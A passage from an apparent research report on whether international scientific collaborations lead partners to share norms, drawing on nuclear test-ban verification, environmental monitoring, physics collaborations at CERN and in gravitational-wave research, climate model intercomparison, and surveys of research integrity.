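Participants also found it hard to keep to the agreed formats. At the Washington centre, Romney and colleagues had to keep rewriting the program that read incoming messages, because participants kept departing from the rules in new ways. The group was partly at fault, because its instructions were unclear in places and its definitions incomplete. Some analysts did not know where a "local" event ended and a "regional" one began. Although the network was meant to find hidden explosions, others left out weak local events, most of which they took for quarry blasts, because they thought the information useless.

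The group responded by recommending clearer definitions, wider use of digital seismographs and more reliable links between stations and the telecommunications system. It also wanted to make weekly progress reports compulsory, because the ones participants had improvised during the test had helped the coordinator find blockages.

One standard from the first test soon spread further. An international association of seismologists adopted the 1985 edition of the International Seismic Code, which incorporated the message scheme that the group had developed for the test. This is good evidence of spillover, because Romney and colleagues identify the scheme's source and the code was for seismologists in general. The standard was also easy to accept, because nobody had to give anything up to change a message heading.

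Sharing waveforms was more sensitive. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging them, and the group made them part of its second test. The proposal came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and Ringdal and colleagues describe a new atmosphere in the group from that time. Ten years of joint work may have helped Soviet experts argue for the exchange at home, but the timing suggests the change of leadership in Moscow mattered more.

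The second test went better in several respects. Fewer than 2 per cent of its 36,000 messages contained format errors (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), whereas in 1984 about 5 per cent had contained format errors or garbled characters, a slightly broader category. But about 20 per cent of signal reports arrived late, and the centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. More seriously, the four centres followed a common procedure but did not produce essentially identical results, as with the mice in Portland, Albany and Edmonton. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres, and about 60 per cent by at least three.

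The conference's report also acknowledges that the group had "not yet" addressed how to identify the source of a signal, although it called this crucial for governments monitoring a ban. The group had been meeting for 15 years, and its full name included the words "to detect and identify seismic events". According to the report, the group had no common data to begin with until the second test. But identification was also the part of the technical work that came closest to accusing a government, so it was convenient for the group to work on everything else first.

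For the third test, the group replaced the competing centres with a single centre. *GSETT 3*, a paper by its planners, describes the aim as an "operationally realistic" trial of rapid data collection and processing. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. The prototype centre ran continuously for five years and published reviewed bulletins covering 99,212 events. Scientists from many countries came to help run it, and Console says its bulletins markedly improved those of two established earthquake agencies.

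### From the tests to the treaty

Governments began negotiating a complete ban in 1994, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty's seismic network, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, closely resembles the one in the third test. The CTBTO, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, took over the prototype centre's software in stages and finished in early 2002. Many members of the group went on to work for the organisation or represent their countries there.

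The treaty also provides for networks that detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material. The group's former leaders say that negotiators modelled all three on the seismic network. The complete system has 337 facilities, of which the organisation had certified 303 when Ringdal and colleagues finished their book in 2021. The system preserves the old division of labour, in which the secretariat supplies data but member states must decide for themselves whether somebody has broken the treaty.

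The group's design thus became a formal international standard, the fifth level of convergence. The CTBTO also credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments lacked the will to negotiate one, but this is harder to establish. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and the end of the Cold War probably explains why they then wanted a treaty. The group's work better explains why a tested network was ready by that time.

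### Why the insiders think it worked

The group's former leaders say it succeeded mainly because scientific institutions in many countries contributed large resources. They describe the formal sessions in Geneva as a small, visible part of the work. They also credit the group's long mandates and its freedom to choose its leaders and manage its own work. The link to the disarmament conference gave the experts access to diplomats and an official reason to organise tests around the world.

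This is plausible. The meetings between 1958 and 1973 provide a rough comparison, because they brought together similar experts without a continuing mandate and achieved less. But superpower relations and computers changed over the same decades, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mandate.

The people making these claims are judging their own work. Console was an Italian delegate, and two other insiders reviewed his presentation. Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout, and he and his co-authors say their experiences colour their account. Dahlman chaired the group for its last 13 years, then led the Vienna organisation's working group on verification for another ten. The CTBTO says he later oversaw a project to assess "independently" whether the verification system was ready. This doesn't make their account wrong, but an outsider might have given more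 weight to American money. In 1984, for at least part of the test, the American data centre sent in the measurements from Bolivia, Kenya, Pakistan, Thailand and Zimbabwe.

Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar group on verifying nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. The two governments stress that its work would be neither a substitute for disarmament nor a prerequisite for it.

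### A shared network without a fully shared ban

India and Pakistan both contributed data to the 1984 test, and Pakistan's experts were still attending sessions in 1991. India blocked the test-ban treaty at the Geneva conference in 1996, and neither country has signed it. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the network they had helped to develop detected the explosions.

The treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists nine that have not, including the United States, China, India and Pakistan. Russia revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023, but it remained a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. China, which has never ratified the treaty, announced in 2017 that it had five certified stations. Both governments have accepted the technical standard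 without fully committing to the norm.

NTI records that four monitoring sites in Russia went offline in August 2019, days after a mysterious explosion there. Whatever caused the outages, a network that relies on national institutions to send data is vulnerable when a government would prefer to withhold it.

Ringdal and colleagues argue that the treaty has nevertheless established an international norm against testing. The record supports this, since countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and very few afterwards, and only states that had not signed the treaty have openly tested since 1998. But this restraint is difficult to credit to joint research. American and Soviet experts cooperated in the group through the 1980s while their governments continued nuclear testing, and both governments stopped before the group's third test began. If working together changed what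 the participants thought was right, it did not affect government policy for well over a decade, and it did not prevent India and Pakistan from testing in 1998.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union also tried working together directly. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified the treaty, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, first in Nevada on 17 August and then at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Ringdal and colleagues report that their Norwegian institute helped resolve a disagreement between the two sides. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

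Each country hosted the other, so neither had to reveal its test site without seeing the other's. The experiment gave negotiators methods that both sides had tried under the same conditions. But the two governments had already decided to negotiate and commissioned the experiment to help them do so. It also concerned how to enforce a limit they had accepted 14 years earlier. The United States continued to test until 1992.

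### Haas and the Mediterranean

Pollution control provides stronger evidence that joint research changes governments. In 1975 the countries around the Mediterranean adopted an action plan under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), although several were in bitter dispute, including Israel and its Arab neighbours. More than 80 laboratories took part in a joint monitoring programme, and UNEP gave equipment and training to those in poorer countries. The governments signed a framework convention in 1976 and in 1980 agreed to control pollution from the land, which required far more from their industries and cities.

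Haas (1989), in *Do Regimes Matter?*, credits this development to an epistemic community of ecologists and marine scientists. Joint work gave these experts data, money and standing at home, and some advised or entered their governments. His main evidence is that governments supported the plan more strongly and adopted broader controls in countries where members of the community had gained a firm position. Algeria's government, for example, had regarded environmental protection as a threat to industrial development but changed its position after its own experts gained influence. Haas also considers whether France, the strongest country involved, had imposed its preferences, but he thinks this could not explain why the rules expanded to cover more kinds of pollution.

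Haas's comparison is consistent with experts changing policy, but it does not show whether their influence came before governments' concern about pollution. A government that appoints marine scientists to a new environment ministry has presumably begun to take pollution seriously. Governments also had other reasons to act. France, Italy and later Greece and Spain had to follow European Community law on water quality, tourist resorts wanted clean beaches, and UNEP's equipment gave poorer countries a reason to join whatever they thought of the science. Jon Birger Skjærseth, a Norwegian political scientist who reassessed the plan in the 1990s, was more sceptical about its practical effect on pollution. Haas could be right that experts changed official policy, the second level of convergence, even if factories and sewage works went on polluting much as before.

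### Monitoring acid rain

European countries on both sides of the Cold War monitored acid rain together. Scandinavian scientists suspected that sulphur from British and continental power stations was killing fish in their lakes. A study by eleven Western countries between 1972 and 1977 confirmed that sulphur crossed borders in large quantities. From 1977 a wider programme, EMEP, included Eastern Europe. Its stations took comparable samples of air and rain, and modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow used emissions and weather data to estimate how much of each country's pollution landed in the others.

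A country that complains about a neighbour's pollution can use such estimates to calculate how much a cut there would help. If 20 of the 50 units of sulphur that fall on a country come from one neighbour, a 30 per cent cut by that neighbour reduces the total by 6 units, or 12 per cent. In 1979 East and West signed a convention on air pollution across borders, and in 1985 21 countries agreed to cut either their sulphur emissions or the amount they sent abroad by at least 30 per cent. The option to cut only what they sent abroad suited the Soviet Union, which could meet the target by cutting emissions near its western border. It was also reluctant to publish detailed figures for its own emissions.

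The cuts that followed are weaker evidence for the success of joint research than they appear, because many signatories had already planned reductions of that size, as Marc Levy (1993) found in *European Acid Rain*. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, compared countries that ratified the 1985 agreement with those that did not. The ratifiers cut their emissions more, but the agreement had no discernible effect once the analysis allowed for the kinds of countries that chose to ratify. This is selection as this report defines it. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, explain that choice by arguing that governments favour strict rules when pollution harms their own country badly and is cheap to reduce. West Germany, for example, dropped its opposition to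 controls in 1982 after alarm about its own dying forests.

These criticisms apply to the 1985 agreement more than to the monitoring, which could have influenced governments before they signed anything. Britain is a difficult case for that view because it had taken part in the measurements since 1972 but refused to join the agreement in 1985. It accepted large cuts in 1988 under a European Community directive. By then, the shared evidence, pressure from its neighbours and binding law were all pushing it towards cuts.

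## Observation inside physics and climate collaborations

Sociologists who spend years observing a collaboration's meetings have less to defend than the former leaders of the Group of Scientific Experts, and can see what members do when a rule becomes inconvenient. Many of their best-known studies are about physics, where large collaborations started early.

### How an experiment became an author

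Karin Knorr Cetina began observing physicists at CERN in the late 1980s. She first followed UA2, an experiment with about 100 physicists, and then ATLAS, which was heading for 2,000. *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares the physicists with molecular biologists, who usually had their own projects, cared about whose name came first on a paper, and often quarrelled over credit when they worked together. Papers from the CERN experiments listed every member of the collaboration in alphabetical order.

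Her explanation begins with the detector. One institute builds the part that measures energy, another builds the electronics, and others write the software that reconstructs particle paths. A physicist who finds an interesting bump in a graph relies on work by hundreds of colleagues and can't check most of it. If physicists published their findings alone, few institutes would want to spend ten years building the parts that get no publicity. The experiment's leaders couldn't order them to, because the institutes pay their own staff and can leave.

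The same dependence leads to internal review. Because every member signs the paper, an error would embarrass them all, so each has a reason to read the draft and a claim to be heard. Physicists present an analysis at a series of meetings, where colleagues question it, and the draft circulates through the whole collaboration before outsiders see it. Several groups may also analyse the same data separately so that the others can compare their results.

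This is good evidence that joint work can produce a norm of conduct, since no funder had to impose it. However, Knorr Cetina compared disciplines, and the institutes did not bring opposing national customs for the work to reconcile. Selection probably also explains some of the harmony, because a physicist who wants her own name on a discovery can choose another field.

### Fifty-three collaborations compared

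An ethnographer can follow only one or two collaborations closely. The American Institute of Physics studied a broader sample, interviewing more than 450 scientists from nearly 60 collaborations, or about eight per project (Warnow-Blewett, Genuth and Weart 2001). Each project involved at least three institutions, and the fields ranged from particle physics to medical physics.

Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum (2002), in *The organization of scientific collaborations*, sorted 53 collaborations into four types:

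- Bureaucratic collaborations have written rules, a hierarchy and a clear division of labour.
- Leaderless collaborations also have a formal administration, but no single scientist in charge.
- Non-specialised collaborations have leaders but fewer formal rules and a looser division of labour.
- Participatory collaborations make decisions collectively and write little down.

Particle physics was overwhelmingly participatory, and Chompalov and colleagues warn against treating it as typical of science. They also found that the more a collaboration's members depended on one another to collect, analyse and report data, the less formal its organisation was and the more dispersed its leadership. Warnow-Blewett and colleagues explain this by distinguishing collaborations that only build an instrument, and let each researcher use the data as she likes, from those that require members to agree on an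 interpretation before anyone publishes. Members of the second kind insist on an equal say because the collaboration controls what most affects their careers.

Shrum, Chompalov and Genuth (2001), in *Trust, conflict and performance in scientific collaborations*, found no relationship between trust and performance, whereas the American Academy of Arts and Sciences holds that large projects are more likely to succeed when partners build their relationships on trust and respect. The 2001 study also found that trust was no higher among partners who had worked together before. Collaborations with more trust had less conflict, though it is unclear which caused which. Shrum and colleagues add that bureaucratic organisation can divide a project so thoroughly that the work hardly resembles collaboration. If so, formal rules can substitute for shared norms and may even remove opportunities for norms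 to develop.

The evidence on performance came from participants' own assessments. They were more likely to consider a project successful if its funding had been uncertain. This may mean that only the best projects survived a funding crisis, or that participants were proud of having survived one.

The ethnographies are similarly biased towards collaborations that last, because an observer can spend ten years only with one that survives that long. The records of troubled programmes tend to be budgets and audits instead. NASA, for example, cancelled its half of a two-spacecraft mission to study the Sun's poles after a budget cut, and its European partners complained of a broken agreement. At ITER, the international fusion project in France, a 2013 review found that the central organisation could not manage the members' national agencies. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes both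 cases mainly as failures of funding and management, so its accounts give little evidence of what the partners came to think was right.

### When to publish a coincidence

The sociologist Harry Collins first visited gravitational-wave laboratories in 1972, during a 7,000-mile drive around North America that he described to Physics Today. He followed the field for decades, so he could observe both a disagreement between research groups and what happened after they agreed on common rules.

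Gravitational waves are ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In the 1990s, most detectors in operation were metal bars. Pizzella (2016), in *Personal recollections*, describes EXPLORER, an aluminium bar three metres long that his group from Rome ran at CERN. He estimates that an exploding star in our galaxy would make a bar vibrate by about a billionth of a billionth of a metre. Heat makes it vibrate ten times as far, even at one degree above absolute zero.

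A single bar therefore records thousands of false signals, and physicists look for signals that appear in two distant bars at the same moment. Suppose that each bar reports 10,000 candidates in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that two candidates match if they fall within a window of 0.1 seconds. Chance alone should produce about one match:

expected matches = 10,000 × 10,000 × 0.1 ÷ 8,640,000 ≈ 1.2

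Physicists shift one bar detector's record by a few seconds, count its matches with the other detector's record, and repeat this many times to find the average number expected by chance. A real gravitational wave should cause extra matches when the records are not shifted. No group can obtain this result alone, so two groups must agree on whether to publish it.

Groups at Frascati, near Rome, and in Perth, Australia, were willing to publish such comparisons earlier than the group at Louisiana State University. *The meaning of data* (Collins, 1998) calls the Italian approach "evidential collectivism", in which a laboratory may publish a suggestive result and let the scientific community work out what it means. It calls the American approach "evidential individualism", in which a laboratory should satisfy itself that a result is right before anyone else sees it.

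Both positions are reasonable. A star explodes only once, so if a laboratory keeps quiet about a possible signal, other observers may not think to check their own records from the same night. But if laboratories publish every promising excess, most of the reports will be wrong. The field had already been embarrassed by the American physicist Joseph Weber, who had been reporting waves since 1969 that others could not confirm. Collins also considers the funding of LIGO, a much more expensive American detector that used lasers, important background. Another false alarm would presumably have made LIGO harder to defend.

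To solve this, LSU made its partners analyse the data blind. It supplied its record as a loop with one true starting point and 999 false ones. Normally, analysts might try fifty ways of filtering the data and, without meaning to cheat, prefer the one that gave the largest excess. With the loop, they could not tell which starting point represented simultaneous signals, so they had to settle their methods before finding out. Collins calls this "involuntary blinding" and describes it as a way to enforce a uniform approach. Like the funder in the data-sharing game, LSU could set the terms because it had something its partners needed.

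### The veto and its limits

In July 1997 the groups that operated five bars formed the International Gravitational Event Collaboration. *Initial operation of the International Gravitational Event Collaboration*, by Prodi, Heng and colleagues, reports its main rules. Each group would supply a list of candidate signals in a common format, with the time and strength of each signal and the noise level. Nobody could publish results from the exchanged lists unless every group agreed. The groups kept their own, very different methods for filtering the raw data.

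The first joint analysis, of data from 1997 and 1998, found no more matches than expected by chance. In the shared data, Rome's two bars, EXPLORER and NAUTILUS, had five matches, compared with about seven expected by chance.

The veto did not cover a group's work with its own bars. The Rome group re-examined its 1998 data, taking account of the energy and direction of possible signals, and reported a small excess. Astone, Babusci and colleagues then reported another, from 2001, in *Study of the coincidences between the gravitational wave detectors EXPLORER and NAUTILUS*. It fell within two hours of the sidereal day (the day measured by the stars) when the bars were well placed to detect waves from the Milky Way. There were seven matches between the detectors, compared with 1.7 expected by chance.

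The American physicist Lee Samuel Finn disputed this in *No statistical excess in EXPLORER/NAUTILUS observations in the year 2001*, concluding that the data showed no excess. Part of his argument concerned how many time periods the group had examined. For a two-hour period chosen in advance, the probability of seven or more matches by chance is 0.18 per cent. But a day contains 24 overlapping two-hour periods, and if any of them would have counted as interesting, the probability rises to as much as 4 per cent (24 × 0.18). Over the whole day there were 31 matches against an expected 25, which would happen by chance about one time in seven.

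In *Comments on the 2001 run of the EXPLORER/NAUTILUS gravitational wave experiment*, Astone, Babusci and colleagues replied that the correction was unfair because they had chosen the galaxy as the likely source beforehand. They conceded that their data could not support a claim of detection and that a couple of their phrases had suggested otherwise. They still thought it right to publish an "interesting indication" that others could soon confirm or refute.

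Four years after the 1997 agreement, the rule on joint publication had not changed how the Rome group handled results from its own detectors. But in its separate analysis of the 2001 data, the group did adopt a technical standard, the international collaboration's latest rule for how close in time two signals must be to count as coincident. At the third level, home practice, the group therefore converged on a method of measurement but not on the norm about publishing.

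### The rules of LIGO and Virgo

LIGO and Virgo, a laser detector near Pisa, signed their first agreement in 2007. LIGO and Virgo's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2014) replaced it with rules much broader than those for the bars:

- All the gravitational-wave data are open to both collaborations, and neither may analyse such data separately.
- Members may not discuss results with outsiders until both collaborations approve their release.
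- A member who deliberately leaks results may face expulsion.
- Papers that report observations carry a single alphabetical list of authors.

The bar groups had kept the right to publish results from their own instruments, which allowed the Rome papers. LIGO and Virgo largely gave up that right, but each may use its own data independently if their governing bodies cannot settle a conflict. They also kept separate governing bodies and separate rules on who counts as an author.

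LIGO and Virgo's *Attachment A to the Memorandum of Agreement Between VIRGO and LIGO* (2019) requires each analysis group to have a leader from each collaboration and a joint committee to review every result. An invitation to give a talk about joint results counts as an invitation to both collaborations. Once the data are public, members can write papers with a few colleagues, provided they do not pre-empt the joint publication plan. The rules therefore cover nearly everything members do with unreleased gravitational-wave data, but much less of their other work.

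These collaborations were more interdependent than most and also highly formal, contrary to the pattern Chompalov and colleagues found. One reason may be that two established organisations were joining forces, each with its own leaders to satisfy. People may also have put their expectations in writing because of the disputes over the bars.

In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) describes the culture that went with such rules. For 18 months he watched physicists argue over a simultaneous jump in LIGO's two detectors, which had appeared in autumn 2007. A small team had secretly planted the signal to test everyone else. When a real wave arrived on 14 September 2015, the collaborations spent five months checking it before announcing it. They had more trouble keeping it secret, and Pizzella notes that *Nature* was reporting rumours of a detection by 30 September.

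### Whether the physicists changed their minds

The Rome group's procedures did change. By 2005 its members had joined a new search with the bars, which *Results of the IGEC-2 search for gravitational wave bursts during 2005* (Astone, Babusci and colleagues, 2007) describes. Every group added a secret time shift to its list and revealed it only after they had settled the analysis. Blinding, which had been involuntary in LSU's case, was now a procedure that all the groups followed. They aimed for no more than one false alarm in a century, and found no waves. Each group still filtered its own data in its own way.

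It is less clear that beliefs changed. In *Studying the coincidence excess between EXPLORER and NAUTILUS during 1998* (2005), Babusci, Cavallari and five other members of the Rome group returned to the 1998 excess and asked astrophysicists whether they knew of anything unusual in the sky at the time. This is a clear example of evidential collectivism. But the paper on the 2001 data had 26 authors, so some of the group may no longer have thought the question worth asking.

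Pizzella was one of the seven but did not co-author the 2007 paper on the joint search. In his recollections he accepts that the excesses were "not sufficient to make any claim", partly because no other detector supported them. He also says that the best opportunity for an important discovery slipped away in 1998. During ten days that September, the two bars had 21 matches, compared with 8.1 expected by chance, and no other detector was working well enough to check them. He seems to accept the common standard for a claim but still regret how the field handled a suggestive result.

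Other members of the Rome group moved into the new system. Fulvio Ricci, whom Pizzella lists among the Rome researchers, was Virgo's spokesperson when the collaborations announced the first detection in 2016. He may have found the arguments for caution convincing, or he may have followed the rules because his position required it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing how former members of the group treat weak signals in projects without such rules.

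The common rules also moved a little towards the Italian position. Under the 2019 attachment, the collaborations issue rapid public alerts for all interesting signals so that astronomers can look for a matching flash. The collaborations accept that some alerts will be wrong, which was presumably easier once nobody doubted that the waves existed.

### Claims and data at CERN

Particle physicists deal with the same problem by separating publication from claiming a discovery. They measure an excess in standard deviations, or sigmas, and by convention call it a "discovery" only if it reaches at least five. If there is nothing new to find, the probability of an upward fluctuation that large is about 1 in 3.5 million. At three sigma, which physicists usually call "evidence", the probability is 1 in 740, so someone who looks in 1,000 places should expect one or two such excesses by chance.

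The five-sigma threshold originated outside CERN. In 1968 the American physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated how many graphs his colleagues examined each year and advised theorists to wait for effects of nearly five sigma. He thought experimenters could publish weaker effects if they understood that somebody had to repeat the experiment. The Rome group said something similar in 2003.

ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), followed this practice in December 2015. Both reported signs of a possible new particle, at 3.6 and 2.6 sigma respectively, but after they allowed for the number of places they had looked, the figures fell to 2.0 and 1.2 sigma. Neither claimed a discovery. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the possible particle, but the signal disappeared the following summer when more data came in.

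The threshold guards against chance fluctuations but not faulty equipment. In 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy that detected neutrinos sent from CERN, reported at six sigma that they had travelled faster than light. The result was wrong, mainly because of a loose cable. Several members had declined to sign the paper, so members of a collaboration that publishes collectively can still disagree about when to publish.

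ATLAS and CMS use different detectors and keep their analyses separate, since two independent answers are more convincing than one. But they sometimes combine their results. In 2011 they published a common statistical procedure for the search for the Higgs boson, and in 2015 they combined their measurements of its mass. The basic principle is to weight each result by one divided by the square of its uncertainty.

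| | Mass (GeV) | Uncertainty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 125.36 | 0.41 | 5.9 |
| CMS | 125.02 | 0.30 | 11.1 |
| Weighted average | 125.14 | 0.24 | 17.1 |

The paper, which had 5,154 authors, reported a value of 125.09, with the same uncertainty of 0.24. The physicists got this value by fitting the underlying measurements together instead of averaging the two experiments' final results. They also had to agree on which errors the experiments shared, because counting a shared error as two independent ones would make the result look too precise.

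Data release has been slower than in genomics. Under a policy that CERN adopted in 2020, the four main LHC experiments start to release data suitable for research about five years after collecting them. They aim to release all but the rawest data, which outsiders could hardly use, by the time an experiment closes. CMS began publishing research data in 2014, and ATLAS made its first large release of such data in 2024. The delay gives the people who built the detectors the first chance to use the data, a protection that the Bermuda Principles removed in genomics.

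CERN's different rules reach different distances:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Whether it reaches members' work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Collective authorship and internal review | Members who use an experiment's unreleased data | No. A member who writes about a new sensor with two colleagues can publish under three names |
| Five-sigma threshold | Nobody formally, though particle physicists expect it of one another | Yes, and it has spread to other fields |
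| Common statistical procedure | ATLAS and CMS | Partly. Both also used it in their separate searches for the Higgs boson |
| Open data policy | The four main LHC experiments | No. A university can keep the data from its other experiments closed |

The five-sigma threshold probably spreads because physicists have learned it and expect others to ask about it. LIGO reported its first detection at more than five sigma, and one of its former directors, Barry Barish, had come from particle physics. The Rome group's best two hours in 2001 were just under three sigma.

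### Common experiments on different climate models

Climate modellers have standardised a great deal without trying to make their models alike. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme started in 1995, modelling groups around the world run the same experiments and publish the results together. Eyring and colleagues (2016) set out the design of its sixth phase. To take part, a group had to simulate the climate since 1850 and run four standard experiments:

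- the atmosphere since 1979, with observed sea temperatures
- several centuries under conditions from before industrialisation
- a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide
- an increase in carbon dioxide of 1 per cent a year, which doubles it in 70 years.

The groups also had to supply their output in a common file format, with agreed names and units. For example, every group stores the air temperature near the ground as "tas", in kelvin. A researcher can then compare a model from Tokyo with one from Hamburg without learning how either group organises its own files. The files work as boundary objects, since the groups can share them without agreeing on how clouds form.

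These are conditions of membership, and groups have a strong reason to accept them because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relies heavily on CMIP results. The file conventions have also spread beyond members to space agencies, which now prepare some satellite records in the same format so that modellers can compare them with simulations.

The rules do not cover tuning. A model can't represent every cloud, so it uses approximate values for things such as how fast ice crystals fall, and modellers adjust these until the simulated climate looks realistic. An error of only 3 watts per square metre, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 340 watts of sunlight the Earth receives on average, would eventually warm a typical model by more than 2°C.

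*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin et al., 2017) reports a survey answered by 23 modellers in connection with a 2014 workshop. Nearly all adjusted their models to balance the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, but they disagreed about whether to aim for the warming observed in the twentieth century. According to a later account by Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), 35 per cent rated matching that warming as very important or decisive, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all.

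The disagreement is about scientific conduct. If modellers tune a model to match past warming, the match is no longer independent evidence that the model is right. But everyone in the field already knows how much the Earth has warmed, and a model that reproduces that warming badly is of limited use for predictions. Mauritsen and Roeckner explain that their group in Hamburg deliberately made its model less sensitive to carbon dioxide for this reason. After almost twenty years of common experiments, the modellers had no shared norm on the question. The survey was small and there was no earlier one to compare it with, so their views may once have differed even more.

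The models' results have not clearly converged either. Zelinka and colleagues (2020) found that the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C across models in CMIP's sixth phase, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in the fifth. The two phases included different sets of models, so the wider range does not prove that any given group's results moved away from the rest. Scientists use the spread as a rough guide to their uncertainty, and tuning models to agree would make that uncertainty look smaller than it is, so the spread is not necessarily a failure.

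Some models do resemble one another, but often simply because they share code. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) traced the ancestry of the models and found that many groups had borrowed code from others or inherited it from a common ancestor, though CMIP did not require them to.

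## Surveys and publication records

Unlike CERN and the climate modelling project, most international research involves a few people who share a grant or write a few papers together, with no ethnographer observing them. If joint research generally led partners to share norms, we would expect to see some sign of it in surveys of ordinary scientists and in the papers they publish.

### A survey of eight societies

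Between 2013 and 2015, a team based at Rice University in Texas surveyed biologists and physicists in France, Hong Kong, India, Italy, Taiwan, Turkey, Britain and the United States. The survey was mainly about religion, with international collaboration as a side topic. *A Global Lab* (Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team invited 22,525 scientists from a list of 61,020 and received 9,422 replies, a response rate of 42 per cent. The number of respondents ranged from 326 in Hong Kong to 1,989 in the United States.

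In 2020 Kirstin Matthews, Erin Yang, Steven Lewis and two colleagues published findings on collaboration that appear to come from this survey. Most respondents said international collaboration was important, but far fewer took part in it. The obstacles they named included a lack of funding for international work, limits on sharing data and materials, and differences in academic standards. Rice University's *Global scientific collaboration hindered by politics, says Baker Institute study* (2020) adds visas, time zones and language. Some Indian and Turkish scientists described prejudice that made it harder for them to publish or speak at conferences. Several Americans mentioned their country's arms export rules, and one said, "The FBI visits me about once a year concerning my collaborations in China."

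The complaint about academic standards is the most relevant here, but it has two possible explanations. Scientists may have worked with foreign colleagues and found that their standards still differed, which would count against the idea that joint work removes such differences. Or they may have expected problems and decided not to collaborate, in which case the collaborations that did go ahead would mostly involve people who already agreed. We would need to compare the answers of experienced collaborators with those of scientists who had never worked abroad to tell which explanation is right.

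Limits on sharing often come from laws, which partners cannot change by agreeing with each other. *Towards the international interoperability of clinical research networks for rare diseases* describes the same problem among networks that run medical studies, where the obstacles include separate ethics reviews, differing national rules on trials and a lack of common data standards. Some European networks are not allowed to work with companies at all. Two doctors who agree on how to run a trial could therefore still have to run it differently.

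### What team members never discussed

Surveys of this size cannot capture the small misunderstandings of daily work. Dusdal and Powell belonged to a team of ten researchers, based at universities in several countries, who studied the worldwide growth of science. One doctoral student said that junior researchers in the student's Asian country listened to the senior scholar, with "no equal conversations". The student also thought that Asian colleagues liked to work overtime, and knew that one of the project's leaders never would. Nobody talked in advance about who had to deliver what by when, because each member assumed that the others understood.

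According to Dusdal and Powell, spending time in other parts of the team helped members overcome their fears and speak more openly to people of different rank. This fits Checkel's expectation that newcomers change most. But some of the Asian doctoral students were also studying at an American university, where they would presumably have encountered the same openness without the project.

Most of the team's agreement probably predated the project. Its leaders had known one another for ten to twenty years, and the head of the project chose most of the members, many of whom he had trained, hosted or worked with.

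### Surveys of research integrity

Several larger surveys have asked scientists directly about their conduct. The biggest, *Researchers on research integrity* (Allum, Reid and colleagues, 2023), compared about 2,300 researchers in the United States with about 45,000 in Europe, all of whom had published articles between 2016 and 2020. Of the Americans, 74 per cent were very confident that their own research met high standards of integrity, compared with 52 per cent of the Europeans. Europeans also admitted to more questionable practices, and were twice as likely to report doing research without ethical approval or failing to disclose a conflict of interest.

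American and European scientists have worked together for generations, so these gaps are some evidence against the idea that collaboration reliably evens out norms. The gaps may have causes other than different norms, though. Allum and colleagues point out that formal requirements for ethical approval vary between countries and institutions. Europeans may also be more willing to admit lapses.

Other answers in the survey support the claim more. When asked whose opinion of their research they valued most, 66 per cent of respondents chose their scholarly community, meaning people who publish in the same journals and go to the same conferences. Only 12 per cent chose their own department. Respondents also said they learned most about research integrity from this community and their collaborators. So collaborators may well pass norms on to each other, but these answers do not show whether foreign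 collaborators had any particular influence.

All these findings depend on who replied. Three other surveys show how much participation varies: *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, on questionable practices; *Perceptions of plagiarism by biomedical researchers*; and *Research Integrity Among PhD Students at the Faculty of Medicine*.

| Survey | People surveyed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
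| Ecklund and colleagues | Biologists and physicists in eight societies | 42% |
| Allum and colleagues | Published authors in 34 countries | 7.2% |
| *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* | Researchers in five countries | 22% in Denmark, 5% in Britain, 2% in the United States |
| *Perceptions of plagiarism by biomedical researchers* | Biomedical researchers in Europe and China | 4.2%, and lower in China than in Europe |
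| *Research Integrity Among PhD Students at the Faculty of Medicine* | Medical doctoral students in Denmark, Norway and Sweden | 77.7% |

If 7.2 per cent of the people invited reply to a survey and half of them admit to some practice, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere between 3.6 and 96.4 per cent. Allum and colleagues weighted their results by country, field and number of papers, which helps, but weighting cannot show whether people who had engaged in the practices surveyed were less likely to answer. Comparisons between countries are riskier still, because Danes replied at eleven times the American rate. In the plagiarism survey, the researchers suspected that many Chinese scientists seldom used email in daily life, so inviting people by email may also have skewed the comparison.

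The survey of Scandinavian doctoral students had a high response rate, but it asked whether they had used other people's phrases or ideas without permission. The researchers acknowledge that anyone may do this if they cite the source properly, so an honest student could have answered yes.

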